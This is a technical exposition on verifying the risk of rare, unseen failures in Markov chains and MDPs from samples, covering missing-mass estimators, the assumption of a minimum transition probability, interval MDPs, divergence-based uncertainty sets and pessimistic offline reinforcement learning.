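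The normal interval performed worst on the geometric family. Within that family, it did best when probabilities fell slowly, by 10% from one outcome to the next, but the Poisson interval did best when they fell by a factor of ten. With that faster decay, about 42% of samples of size 1,000 contain no outcome seen exactly once or twice. The normal interval for these samples is the single value 0, but the missing mass is never 0, so coverage cannot exceed about 58%. The heuristic interval switches to the Poisson form in such samples and performed well throughout the family. Its advantage was largest in a related problem, estimating the total probability of outcomes seen exactly twice when each outcome is half as likely as the one before. The normal and Poisson intervals each had about 75% coverage there, and the heuristic interval had nearly 100%.

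In the case with a factor of ten, the coverage rose and fell at regular intervals on a logarithmic scale of sample size, which Chang and colleagues could not explain. With ten times as many samples, the same pattern recurs one outcome further down the list. This keeps Good-Turing's ratio from settling at 1 for this distribution, and it probably also causes the rise and fall in coverage.

Two variants did no better overall. One, published by Esty in 1983, subtracts N₁²/n under the square root. The resulting interval is narrower, and its coverage was sometimes much lower. The other, derived from the ratio of G to M, had coverage similar to the normal interval's but was often far wider. The intervals based on guaranteed bounds contained the true value in nearly 100% of samples, but in some cases they ran from 0 to 1 even for fairly large samples.

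None of the three families covers the case of a single isolated failure. Suppose that *failed* has probability 0.001 and that *working* is the only other successor. The normal interval is wrong in the 37% of tests where the failure does not occur, because it gives 0 while M is 0.001. The Poisson interval is wrong in the 37% of tests where the failure occurs exactly once, because M is then 0 and the lower end of the interval is slightly above 0. The heuristic interval always takes the Poisson form here, so its coverage is also only 63%. All of its errors are at the lower end, so an analyst who needs only an upper bound can ignore them.

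The upper end of the Poisson interval is less reliable when there are many rare failures. For the pair with 100 failures, it falls below M in roughly 12% of samples, compared with a nominal rate of 2.5%. The interval accounts for random variation in the number of singletons but not in M, and each missing failure adds 0.003 to M. The upper end of the normal interval is too low in roughly 4% of samples from this pair. The heuristic rule would nearly always select the normal interval here, because the record contains many successors seen once or twice.

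All of these simulations used independent samples. Chang and colleagues also tried the normal interval on the posts of two celebrities on X. They divided each person's posts at random into two parts, computed the interval from one part and counted the new words in the other. There were more new words than the interval predicted. One explanation they offer is that some topics and names are popular only briefly and appear in a single post. A new word repeated within one post is counted several times, although it is one event. A machine that fails several times after one bad restart would produce the same kind of record.

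## What must be assumed about which transitions are possible

Over an unlimited run, the system in the running example is certain to fail if its failure probability p is positive and never fails if p is 0. An upper bound of 0.003 on p allows both cases, so an analyst who wants a useful answer has to add an assumption about which transitions are possible.

### Four levels of knowledge

The table lists the usual assumptions from strong to weak, with their consequences for the example.

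| What the analyst knows in advance | Name of the setting | Probability of ever failing, after 1,000 samples without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The support: *working* and *failed* can both follow | Grey box | 1 |
| The number of successors: two | Grey box, weaker form | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| A lower limit p_min on every nonzero transition probability | Black box | 0 with 95% confidence if p_min is at least 0.003, otherwise anything from 0 to 1 |
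| Nothing | No knowledge | Anything from 0 to 1 |

An analyst who knows the support needs no samples in this example, because p must then be positive. Meggendorfer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to larger models. An MDP often contains end components, which are sets of states where a controller can keep the system forever and still steer it from any state to any other. The exact probabilities inside an end component do not affect the maximum reachability probability. The verifier therefore needs estimates only for the transitions that lead out of it, and can reserve its error probability δ for those.

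The support has to be exactly right, however, because adding doubtful transitions is not always safe. An engineer's list of successors usually contains everything that seems conceivable. If *failed* is on the list but cannot happen, the analysis predicts that the machine is certain to fail, which is only too cautious. But if the list wrongly includes a transition from *jammed* to *repaired*, the analysis predicts that the machine always recovers from a jam, when it never does.

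Ashok and colleagues use the weaker form of the grey box, in which the analyst knows only how many successors each state-action pair has. Once that many different successors have appeared, the analyst knows the whole support for certain, without using any of δ. Until then, the analyst cannot tell whether a missing successor is a failure or harmless. A failure with probability 0.0001 takes 10,000 samples on average to appear, and there is no limit on how many it can take.

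The grey-box and black-box assumptions are not strictly comparable. Knowing a state's successors gives no lower bound on their probabilities, but the successors can be identified from p_min and enough samples. Kueffner and colleagues consider the grey-box assumption slightly stronger because it requires information about every state, while the black-box assumption requires only one number.

Some methods need both a known support and a known p_min. *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) assumes both and cuts off the part of each confidence interval below p_min, so that no transition in the support can have probability 0. Data can contradict these assumptions. If the support includes *failed* and p_min is 0.01, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 samples is at most about 0.00004, so an analyst with such a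 record should doubt either the support or p_min.

At every level, the observer must also be able to recognise which state the system is in. Kueffner and colleagues point out that if the states are only partly visible, no algorithm can answer all questions about unlimited runs, even when the model's structure is known.

### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose a method rules out certain eventual failure after N samples without a failure. For any N, the failure probability per sample, p, can be positive but small enough that such a record is very likely. With N = 1,000 and p = 0.00001, for example, 99% of records contain no failures. Eventual failure is still certain because p is positive, so the method is wrong in 99% of tests instead of the permitted 5%. With a larger N, the same problem occurs at smaller values of p. A method that is valid for every p can therefore never rule out certain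 eventual failure, however long the record without failures.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, give an example in which missing one transition makes the answer wrong by 0.5. A Markov chain reaches its goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters two states, t and u, between which it moves back and forth. If there is also a transition from u to the goal, the chain eventually takes it, so the probability of reaching the goal is 1. This is true however small the transition's probability is, and if that probability is small enough, the transition will almost certainly be absent from the record.

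The same difficulty affects other properties of unlimited runs. Suppose the machine earns one unit per step while it works and nothing after it fails. Its long-run average reward is 1 if p is 0, and 0 if p is positive. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) presents the first algorithm that estimates this average with a confidence guarantee when the transition probabilities and the support are unknown. The algorithm requires p_min.

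Bounding the probability of failure within a time limit requires no assumption about which transitions are possible. Since p is below 0.00299 with 95% confidence, the chance of a failure in the next 100 visits is at most 26%. For more complicated systems, the analyst can sample whole runs of 100 steps and count how many fail.

### Using p_min to show that a set of states has no exit

To prove that a risk is low, a verifier starts with an upper bound of 1 and tries to lower it through repeated updates. If *working* leads only back to itself, each update copies the old bound, so the bound stays at 1. The verifier can lower it to 0 only after proving that the system cannot leave *working*. In larger models, the same problem arises with any set of states in which a run can circulate, so the verifier needs a test for whether the system can leave such a set.

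With p_min, the test is simple. If the set has an exit, at least one of its state-action pairs leaves the set with probability p_min or more. The chance that n samples of this pair all stay inside is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min).

For small p_min, the required number of samples is about ln(1/δ)/p_min, or 3/p_min at δ = 0.05, which is the rule of three solved for n. The samples show that p is below p_min, and by assumption no probability lies between 0 and p_min, so p must be 0. The 1,000 samples in the example are enough if p_min is 0.003, but the test needs 2,995 if p_min is 0.001.

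Every state-action pair in the set needs n samples, but n does not depend on the number of pairs. The test gives a false result only if all n samples from the pair with the exit stay inside the set, and samples from the other pairs cannot make this more likely.

The test must be stricter when the analyst does not choose the set in advance, because a run may circulate in one set, leave it, and then circulate in another, and each set is a new opportunity for error. Daca and colleagues, who introduced the test for Markov chains, allow an error probability of δ/2 for the first set that appears closed, δ/4 for the second, and so on. Each further set adds about 0.69/p_min to the required number of visits. They also count only the visits made after the set first appeared closed, because the set was picked precisely because the earlier visits did not leave it. If the analyst does choose the set in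 advance, about 500 visits to each state give more than 99% confidence at p_min = 0.01. An older method, which fixes the number of runs beforehand from p_min and the number of states, needs on the order of 100^10 runs for a chain with ten states.

Ashok and colleagues extended the test to MDPs. They add up the visits from all runs, so a later run can stop as soon as it enters a set that earlier runs have tested.

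### Using p_min to find the whole support

The exit test shows that runs stay inside a set, but not that the analyst has seen every transition. Knowing the whole support requires more samples. A pair has at most 1/p_min successors, so the counting argument for unseen successors applies with p_min in place of ε. The analyst has seen every successor with confidence 1 − δ once

(1/p_min)(1 − p_min)^n ≤ δ.

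The 1,000 samples gave a bound of 0.0078 on every unseen successor, so they reveal the whole support if p_min is at least that large. The table gives the numbers of samples that the two tests need for one state-action pair at δ = 0.05:

| p_min | To show there is no exit | To show every successor has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 757 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 9,899 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 122,055 |
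| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 16.8 million |

A stricter δ requires comparatively few extra samples. With p_min = 10^−6 and δ = 0.001, the tests need about 6.9 million and 20.7 million samples.

These figures are for a single state-action pair. To learn the support of the earlier model with 1,000 states and four actions, the analyst has to divide δ among 4,000 pairs. With p_min = 10^−6 and δ = 0.001, each pair then needs 29 million samples, or 116 billion in total. Collecting them at a thousand samples per second would take almost four years.

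Another test uses the confidence intervals that the verifier needs anyway. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed successors add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains for any others, so there can be no others. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe this test but print the threshold as p_min, which would end the sampling far too early. Kueffner and colleagues give the correct threshold, 1 − p_min.

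In the running example, this test works as well as the exit test, provided that the analyst named *working* as the expected successor beforehand. Its lower bound is then 0.99701, which leaves less than 0.003 for all other successors combined. But the test needs many more samples when a pair has several common successors. If there are two, each with probability one half, each lower bound is about 0.98/√n below the observed frequency after n samples, and the two gaps together must be smaller than p_min. For p_min = 0.001, this requires about 3.8 million samples, compared with 9,899 for the counting test. The difference arises because this test must estimate the probabilities of the common successors to within about 0.001, which the analyst does not need to do to conclude that nothing is missing.

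Once the analyst has found the support, the grey-box methods apply. Kueffner and colleagues suggest using part of δ, for example half, to find the support and the rest to estimate the probabilities. If the number of states is unknown, they suggest dividing the support's share into shrinking portions so that it covers however many there are, with half of the share for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on.

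### What the extra knowledge is worth in practice

In 2019, Ashok and colleagues measured the difference between the settings. Their algorithm was the first practical one to give confidence guarantees for reachability in MDPs with unknown probabilities. An earlier algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues also required p_min, but it would have taken more than a billion steps to make its first update on a toy example with an even chance of success.

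They ran the new algorithm on 16 benchmark problems, including some games between two players, for up to 30 minutes each. The result for each problem is an interval for the reachability probability, and a width of 1 means that the algorithm has learned nothing. In the black-box setting, the width fell below 0.1 on six problems and stayed at 1 on five. In the grey-box setting, where the algorithm also received the number of successors of each pair, the width fell below 0.01 on 15 of the 16. A selection:

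| Benchmark | States | Interval width, grey box | Interval width, black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ij-3 | 7 | 0 | 0.002 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| ij-10 | 1,023 | 0 | 0.54 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.87 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 |
| mdsm-1 | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |

The number of states does not explain these results well, since rabin-3 has 27 times as many states as ij-10 but a much narrower black-box interval. On several problems, knowing the number of successors turned an almost uninformative interval into an exact answer. One reason is that the black-box algorithm must assume that any unaccounted-for probability might lead straight to the target, while the grey-box algorithm can assign it to the worst of the known successors. Some of the published intervals may be too narrow because of the error in how the original code divided δ.

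Later methods need far fewer samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by up to a factor of 100 by using better intervals and ignoring transitions whose probabilities do not matter. Kueffner and colleagues (2026) achieved an average 50-fold reduction. Their baseline was a version of the 2019 algorithm to which they had added improvements from Meggendorfer and colleagues, so the reduction relative to the original would be larger.

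Both papers assume that the analyst knows the support, so their gains carry over only partly to the black-box setting. Better intervals speed up the test that adds lower bounds, but no statistical method can shorten the exit test. If a transition has probability exactly p_min, a record shorter than the test requires misses it with probability greater than δ, and no method can then tell whether the transition exists. With p_min = 10^−6 and δ = 0.001, showing that a single state has no exit takes 6.9 million samples.

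### One learned model for many properties

A verifier usually checks one property at a time. In *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) asked whether a single learned Markov chain can be accurate for a whole class of properties, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They required that, with confidence 1 − δ, the learned chain give every property in the class a probability within ε of the true one.

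Provably, no learned model can be guaranteed to give accurate probabilities for every property in linear temporal logic, a language for describing what happens along a run. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the learned value is 0.501. The model is accurate for any single toss, but the probability that more than 50.05% of the first 100 million tosses are heads is practically 0 for the real coin and practically 1 for the learned one. Unless the learned probabilities are exactly right, some property of this kind will have very different probabilities in the model and the real system.

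They show that it is possible for the properties of another language, computation tree logic, if the analyst knows the support, meaning which transitions can occur. A typical property is that a run reaches one set of states without first leaving another. They apply Laplace smoothing only to the possible transitions, so the learned chain has the same set of transitions as the real one.

A learned chain can give a very inaccurate answer even if it has the right transitions. Suppose *working* can lead to *failed* or to a safe *shutdown*, each with probability 0.001 per visit, and otherwise the machine stays in *working*. The machine then ends in *failed* with probability 0.5. If the learned probabilities are 0.0005 for *failed* and 0.0015 for *shutdown*, the model gives 0.25 instead. Errors of 0.0005 in two transition probabilities cause an error of 0.25 in the answer, because the answer depends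 on the ratio between two small numbers.

Bazille and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity they call the conditioning of the chain. They take all states from which the target is still reachable but not yet reached. From each of these, they compute the probability that within ℓ steps the run either reaches the target or enters a state from which it no longer can. The conditioning, C, is the smallest of these probabilities. If the errors in each state's transition probabilities add up to at most η, the error in the reachability probability is below

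ℓη / C.

In the example, ℓ is 1, C is 0.002 and η is 0.001, so the bound is 0.5, twice the actual error. The formula works equally well with the conditioning of the learned chain, which the analyst can compute. The required number of samples grows with the square of ℓ/C, so the example needs about 300,000 times as many samples as estimating the one-step probabilities to the same accuracy.

The exact sample sizes in the paper are doubtful. The proof bounds the largest error in a state's transition probabilities, then uses the same bound for their total error, which is always at least twice the largest error. The calculation also relies on the Chen bound, an inequality that Meggendorfer and colleagues could not verify.

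Bazille and colleagues also prove a result that requires knowing neither the support nor p_min. Suppose the machine keeps returning to a starting state until it fails, and we want the probability that it fails before its next return. The chain built from the observed frequencies gives the same probability as the fraction of observed rounds that ended in failure, so learning the chain takes no more data than estimating the probability directly. After 1,000 rounds without a failure, both estimates are 0, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.003 on the risk per round. Each round ends in a failure or a return within a finite time, so an unseen transition cannot change the probability from 0 to 1.

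### Where a value for p_min could come from

Daca and colleagues say that knowing p_min is a light assumption in many realistic cases, and Ashok, Agarwal, Kueffner and their colleagues repeat the argument. For example, chemists typically know limits on the rates of the reactions they model. If a system is written in the modelling language of the verifier PRISM, an analyst can read p_min from the code without building the full set of states, which may be too large to store. Agarwal and colleagues add that knowing this one number is a much weaker assumption than knowing every possible transition.

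These are good reasons when someone has already written the probabilities down and uses sampling only because the model is too large to solve. Even then, p_min can be very small. In one of Daca and colleagues' benchmarks, 21 processes each toss a fair coin at the same time, so each combined outcome has probability 1/2^21, or about 0.0000005. Their method took 570 seconds, while PRISM's exact computation took 1.4 seconds. In another benchmark, six processes each choose a number at random. As the range of numbers increased from 6 to 8 and then to 11, p_min fell from 0.00002 to 0.000004 and then to 0.0000006. The running time rose from 5 to 23 and then to 153 seconds, roughly in proportion to 1/p_min.

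The method works best when p_min is large and the system has many states. On one benchmark with more than 10^15 states and a p_min of 0.5, it finished in 31 seconds, while the exact computation timed out.

Bazille and colleagues observe that a machine's designer often knows which errors can occur but has no lower limit on how often they do. Such a designer could supply the support (the set of possible transitions) but not p_min (a lower bound on their probabilities). The black-box assumption that p_min is known is especially hard to defend for a rare catastrophe. Setting p_min to 0.001 means assuming that the failure either is impossible or happens at least once in a thousand visits on average. Wear, interference and human error give no reason to rule out probabilities between 0 and 0.001, and testing is likely to miss failures that rare.

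A known source of randomness can justify a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If a program's only random input at each step is a 16-bit number, and all its values are equally likely, each possible transition has probability at least 1/65,536. This bound does not apply to transitions caused by hardware faults.

The value of p_min also depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. If *failed* has probability 0.001 and the analyst splits it into 100 equally likely types of failure, each has probability 0.00001. The machine is the same, but the model no longer satisfies p_min = 0.001. The exit test can avoid this problem because its proof uses only the total probability of leaving the set. It is enough to assume that, for each pair, this total is either 0 or at least p_min.

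### When the true probability is below p_min

Suppose the analyst sets p_min to 0.001, sees no failures in 2,995 samples, and certifies with 95% confidence that the machine never fails. If the true failure probability is 0.0001, a test of this size has a 74% chance of showing no failures and producing a false certificate.

In general, if the analyst collects just enough samples for the exit test, the chance of a false certificate is about

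δ^(p/p_min).

The probability that the test misses a failure of probability p equals δ when p is p_min and approaches 1 as p gets smaller. With p_min = 0.01, the test needs only 299 samples, and 97% of tests then miss a failure of probability 0.0001. Assuming a larger p_min reduces the number of samples needed but makes the certificate less reliable. Lowering δ does not make up for a wrong p_min unless the analyst lowers it drastically. At p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.001, the test needs about 6,900 samples, and half of all tests still miss the same failure and certify the machine.

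Data can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it. One failure in 100,000 visits would be strong evidence against p_min = 0.001, which implies an average of at least 100 failures if failure is possible. But a machine that cannot fail and one whose failure probability is far below p_min would both be likely to produce a long record without failures.

Part of the certificate still holds if p_min is wrong. Without any assumption about which transitions are possible, the 2,995 samples show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, so the chance of a failure in the next 100 visits is at most 10%. The same reasoning applies to a larger set of states that has passed the exit test. Each state-action pair in the set leaves it with probability below p_min, so the chance of leaving within N steps is at most N × p_min. The assumption is needed only to conclude that an event with probability below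 p_min is impossible, and an analyst who reports the bound for a limited number of visits does not need that conclusion.

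## How unseen transitions enter the verified result

In an interval MDP, the lower bounds at a state-action pair usually add up to less than 1, and the robust value depends heavily on which successor states receive the leftover probability.

### One update with leftover probability

Suppose the machine in the example can also complete its job. Of 1,000 samples of *continue* in *working*, 900 led back to *working*, 100 to *finished* and none to *failed*. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among the three transitions gives the following Clopper-Pearson intervals, rounded outwards. The last column gives the risk of failure from each state, computed in the previous round.

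| Successor | Times seen | Lower bound | Upper bound | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *working* | 900 | 0.875 | 0.922 | 0.02 |
| *finished* | 100 | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0 |
| *failed* | 0 | 0 | 0.0048 | 1 |

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard algorithm for such an update. It first gives every successor its lower bound. It then hands out the leftover probability, starting with the worst successor and raising each to its upper bound until nothing remains. Here the lower bounds add up to 0.953, which leaves 0.047. *Failed* takes 0.0048, the most it can have, and *working*, the next worst, takes the other 0.0422. The new value of *working* is

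0.0048 × 1 + 0.9172 × 0.02 + 0.078 × 0 = 0.0231.

Repeating the update until the value settles gives a worst-case probability of 0.058 that the machine fails before it finishes, compared with 0.018 from the observed frequencies.

Ashok and colleagues use a simpler update without upper bounds. It weights the value of each observed successor by the lower bound on its transition probability and assigns the value 1 to the remaining probability. This works even with very little data. In their example, one of five samples led to the target and four to a dead end. At δ = 0.1, the lower bound on the probability of the dead end is 0.32, so the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68, compared with a true value of 0.5.

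For the machine, however, the simpler update gives 0.0645 instead of 0.0231, and 0.38 instead of 0.058 when repeated. Most of the leftover 0.047 comes from sampling error, because 1,000 samples do not determine exactly how often the machine finishes rather than continues. Without an upper bound on *failed*, the verifier has to treat this error as possible failure.

The same thing happens with upper bounds if there are many unseen failures. With ten failure states on the list instead of one, their upper bounds add up to more than the leftover probability, so the verifier can assign all of it to failures. The worst-case risk rises to 0.43, although the record is the same. The analyst can bring it back to 0.058 by grouping the ten states into a single event before the test.

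### A state for everything unlisted

Grouping also works for successors that nobody has listed. The analyst adds a state called *unknown* and gives every sampled pair a transition to it, with a lower bound of 0 on the transition's probability. Because nothing is known about what follows, the verifier treats *unknown* as the end of the run and assigns it the worst possible value, which is 1 for the risk of failure and 0 for the probability of completing the job.

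In the example, *unknown* can stand for everything except *working* and *finished*. If the analyst named those two before the test, the upper bound on *unknown* is 0.0048 and the worst-case risk is again 0.058. If the analyst took the list of ordinary successors from the record, they need a bound on the missing mass for the transition to *unknown* instead. The Good-Turing bound of 0.147 would not help, because it is larger than the leftover 0.047.

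An *unknown* state can make an expected cost infinite, such as the average time until the job is done. By the usual convention, a run that never reaches its target has infinite cost, so any positive upper bound on the probability of reaching *unknown*, however small, makes the worst-case expected cost infinite. To get a finite result, the analyst has to cap the cost of an unknown outcome or limit the length of the run.

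### Untried actions

For a state-action pair with no samples, all of the probability is left over. If the machine has a second action, *override*, that nobody has tried, the pessimistic update sends it to *unknown* with probability 1. The effect on the result depends on who chooses the actions. A verifier that must cover every possible choice computes a risk of 1 in any state that offers an untried action, while one that searches for a safe controller avoids that action.

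Offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns a controller from a fixed set of recorded data, uses the same construction. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the analyst can guarantee that its learned distribution is within a distance α of the true one. Every unknown pair leads with probability 1 to an extra state called HALT, where the system stays forever and receives a large penalty at each step. A planner therefore gains nothing by exploiting gaps in the data. The method matched or beat the best earlier results on 12 of 20 standard combinations of task and data set.

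*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar absorbing state but gives it a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. This is pessimistic only if continuing could not earn less than 0. If ordinary operation earns negative rewards, a planner may choose to stop early in an unknown region.

MOReL does not apply its pessimism to unseen successors of known pairs. In the running example, the true distribution of *continue* differs from the observed one by at most 0.003, so the pair counts as known for any α of at least 0.003. The model then uses the observed frequencies unchanged, and *failed* keeps probability 0. The possible error appears only in the theorem that relates the model to reality. If rewards lie between −R and R per step and future rewards lose 1% of their value with each step, the true performance of a controller can be as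 much as 59R below the computed one, which is about 30% of the range of possible values.

The practical version also lacks the guarantee. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the software trains several models on the same data and marks a pair as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. Models trained on the same 1,000 failure-free samples could easily all predict that failure is impossible.

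R-max has the same extra state but gives it the highest possible reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) show why this optimism works for an agent that explores. The agent follows the best policy for its model. If that policy avoids the unknown pairs, its real performance matches the model's, which is nearly optimal. Otherwise the agent is likely to reach an unknown pair and learn something about it, which can happen only a limited number of times because there are finitely many pairs to learn.

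Once a pair has enough samples, R-max also switches to the observed frequencies, which give unseen transitions a probability of zero. This is safe under its theorem because the required number of samples is so large that any transition still unseen has a negligible probability. For a system with two states, rewards of at most 1, an accuracy of 0.1 and 100 steps to approach the long-run average, the formula gives 512 billion samples of each pair.

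*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses optimism to decide what to sample next and pessimism to compute the result it reports. Sampling optimistically requires a setting where trying an unfamiliar action does no harm, such as a simulator or a test rig. Kidambi and colleagues recommend learning from recorded data for healthcare and industrial control, where an expert should approve any experiment.

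### The shape of the uncertainty set

An alternative to intervals is to treat all distributions within some distance of the observed frequencies as not ruled out by the data. The choice of distance determines how much probability an unseen failure can have. The table compares some common choices after 1,000 samples in which the failure never occurred, for pairs with k = 2 and k = 10 possible successors.

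| Uncertainty set, δ = 0.05 | Most that one unseen failure can take, k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate upper bounds | 0.0030 | 0.0053 |
| L1 ball, Weissman radius | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| KL(empirical, true), radius ln(1/δ)/n | 0.0030 | not valid |
| KL(empirical, true), method-of-types radius | 0.017 | 0.070 |
| KL(true, empirical), any radius | 0 | 0 |

**The L1 ball** contains every distribution whose probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most r in total. Moving an amount x from one successor to another changes two probabilities by x each, so the worst successor can gain up to r/2. Weissman's inequality gives a valid radius of √(2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ)/n), which is 0.141 for k = 10, so the worst successor can gain about 0.07. Reducing that gain to 0.003 would take about 550,000 samples.

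The ball is this wide because its radius does not depend on the observed frequencies. A failure with a zero count can therefore gain as much probability as one seen 500 times. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010) point out in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that an L1 ball always allows a transition to the most extreme state, however much evidence there is against it. The worst case can also remove transitions that did occur. With r/2 = 0.07, it can remove a repair that appeared in 50 of the 1,000 samples.

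They compared the two shapes for an agent that explores optimistically on RiverSwim, a small test problem with six states in a row and the largest reward at the far end. The agent cannot reach that end in one step from any of the first four states. With the L1 ball, the agent kept treating such a step as possible, while with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball it learned to dismiss the step and lost less reward on average. In a safety check, the L1 ball would likewise keep including the possibility of a direct jump to disaster.

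KL(empirical, true) sums, over all successors, the observed frequency times the logarithm of its ratio to the true probability. Multiplied by n, it measures how much less likely the record is under a proposed true distribution than under the observed frequencies. A radius of ln(1/δ)/n therefore keeps every distribution that makes the record at least δ times as likely as the observed frequencies do.

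In the running example, the observed frequencies are 1 and 0. If *failed* has probability p, the divergence is −ln(1 − p), so a ball of radius r allows p up to

1 − e^(−r).

With r = ln(1/δ)/n, this is 1 − δ^(1/n), the exact bound that the rule of three approximates. The same limit applies to the total probability of all unseen successors. Reducing the probabilities of all observed successors in proportion makes room for a total unseen probability of x with the smallest possible divergence, which is −ln(1 − x) whatever the observed frequencies.

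This radius is large enough for one failure named in advance, but a ball that must contain the whole true distribution needs a larger one. Mourtada quotes a classical guarantee, from the method of types, with radius (k ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ))/n. For k = 10 and 1,000 samples, it allows an unseen failure a probability of up to 0.070, the same as the L1 ball. The KL ball shrinks faster, and after 100,000 samples it allows up to 0.0012, compared with 0.0070 for the L1 ball. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves on the method-of-types radius for every n and k, with the largest gains when k is large.

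A worst-case calculation with this ball may give the unseen failure less than the maximum probability the ball allows, or none. Filippi and colleagues' algorithm weighs the value of the unseen successor against how far the distribution must move from the estimate to give it probability. If an observed successor is almost as bad as failure, shifting probability there can increase the risk more, and the computed risk is still the worst within the ball.

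**KL(true, empirical)** reverses the roles of the two distributions. It is infinite when a possible outcome has an estimate of 0, which is the motivation for smoothing. If the record contains no failures, no ball of finite radius contains a distribution in which *failed* can occur. The verifier then reports a worst-case risk of 0, however large the radius. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that each order gives a different confidence set, so an analyst who reads only "KL ball" in a tool's description has to find out which order the tool uses.

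### Which distances can revive an unseen outcome

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, give a general test for whether an outcome with observed frequency 0 can receive positive probability. The test applies to φ-divergences, which are distances defined by a function φ of the ratio between the proposed probability and the observed frequency. For an outcome with frequency 0, this ratio is infinite, and giving the outcome probability x increases the distance by x times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. If the limit is finite, the outcome can receive a small probability, which they call popping, but if it is infinite, the probability must stay at 0.

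They also describe a common way to set the radius, based on the approximate distribution of the divergence in large samples. At 95% confidence, this method gives the following limits on the probability of *failed* in the running example. The last column shows the actual confidence of each limit as an upper bound after 1,000 clean samples.

| Divergence | Can revive unseen outcomes | Limit on *failed* | Actual confidence |
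|---|---|---|---|
| χ² distance | Yes | 0.0038 | 98% |
| Burg entropy, which is KL(empirical, true) | Yes | 0.0019 | 85% |
| Hellinger distance | Yes | 0.0010 | 62% |
| KL(true, empirical) | No | 0 | 0% |
| Modified χ² distance | No | 0 | 0% |
| J-divergence (the sum of both KL orders) | No | 0 | 0% |

All six sets have a nominal confidence of 95%. They nearly coincide for common outcomes in large samples but differ greatly at a zero count, because the approximation assumes that every outcome has appeared many times. Even a divergence that can assign positive probability to unseen failures therefore needs a radius with a finite-sample guarantee.

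The term "Kullback–Leibler divergence" is also ambiguous. Love and Bayraksan use it only for the order of the arguments that cannot give positive probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero, and they note that three earlier papers use it for the other order.

In their numerical example, a planner decides how much generating capacity to build, given six scenarios for demand and plant failures. The planner has one observation of each scenario except the most expensive, which has none. With the Burg entropy, the worst-case distribution gives this unobserved scenario a probability of 0.63. A value this large is reasonable after only five observations, because the exact 95% upper bound for an outcome absent from five samples is 0.45, and the planner's set must also cover the other scenarios.

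Love and Bayraksan advise planners to avoid popping if their scenarios come only from observation and they have little theoretical understanding of the problem. This advice is wrong for a safety check. When planners understand little about the problem, a failure may be missing from the data, and a divergence that cannot revive it sets its risk to 0. Their other suggestion is better: using a divergence that can pop when experts have added scenarios that have not yet occurred. Even such a divergence can revive only listed outcomes, so unlisted ones still need the *unknown* state.

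### Replacing a lower bound of zero

Many methods for interval MDPs require a positive lower bound on every transition that exists. Before computing any numbers, a verifier often examines the graph of possible transitions, for example to find states from which the system is certain to reach its target. Suilen, Badings and colleagues explain that this step works for a whole uncertainty set only if all its distributions have the same graph. If an interval includes both 0 and positive values, the worst case can set the probability to 0, which removes the transition and changes the graph.

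Schnitzer and colleagues note that reachability probabilities do not need this restriction, because the robust update can handle such intervals directly. More general temporal properties may need it. The usual remedy is to assume the support is known and replace each lower bound of 0 with a small positive number ε.

For *failed* in the running example, the interval changes from [0, 0.003] to [ε, 0.003], and the worst-case risk stays the same. But for transitions that help the system, the lower bound ε can make the verified result false. Suppose a machine in the state *jammed* can go to *repaired* or *failed*, and neither occurred in 1,000 samples. With δ divided between them, the upper bound on *failed* is 0.0037. If ε is 0.001, the lower bound on *repaired* is 0.001 per step, and the worst-case probability of ending in *failed* is 0.0037/(0.0037 + 0.001), or 0.79. But if the true probabilities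 are 0.001 for failure and 0.00001 for repair, the machine ends in *failed* with probability 0.99, which exceeds the stated bound because the analyst chose an ε larger than the true probability of repair.

Replacing 0 with ε is sound if the transition exists and its true probability is at least ε, which amounts to assuming a p_min. It is also sound for an upper bound on risk if raising that transition's probability can only increase the risk. In other cases, the analyst can repeat the calculation with smaller values of ε. For the jammed machine, the result rises from 0.79 to 0.97 at ε = 0.0001 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks further, so the first answer depended on the assumed ε, not the data.

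Suilen, Parker and colleagues write that their method does not require ε to be below the smallest true probability. They also state that their intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality contain the true MDP with the chosen confidence. These statements cannot both be true, because if ε is 0.001 and a transition has probability 0.0001, the transition's interval excludes the true value whatever data are recorded.

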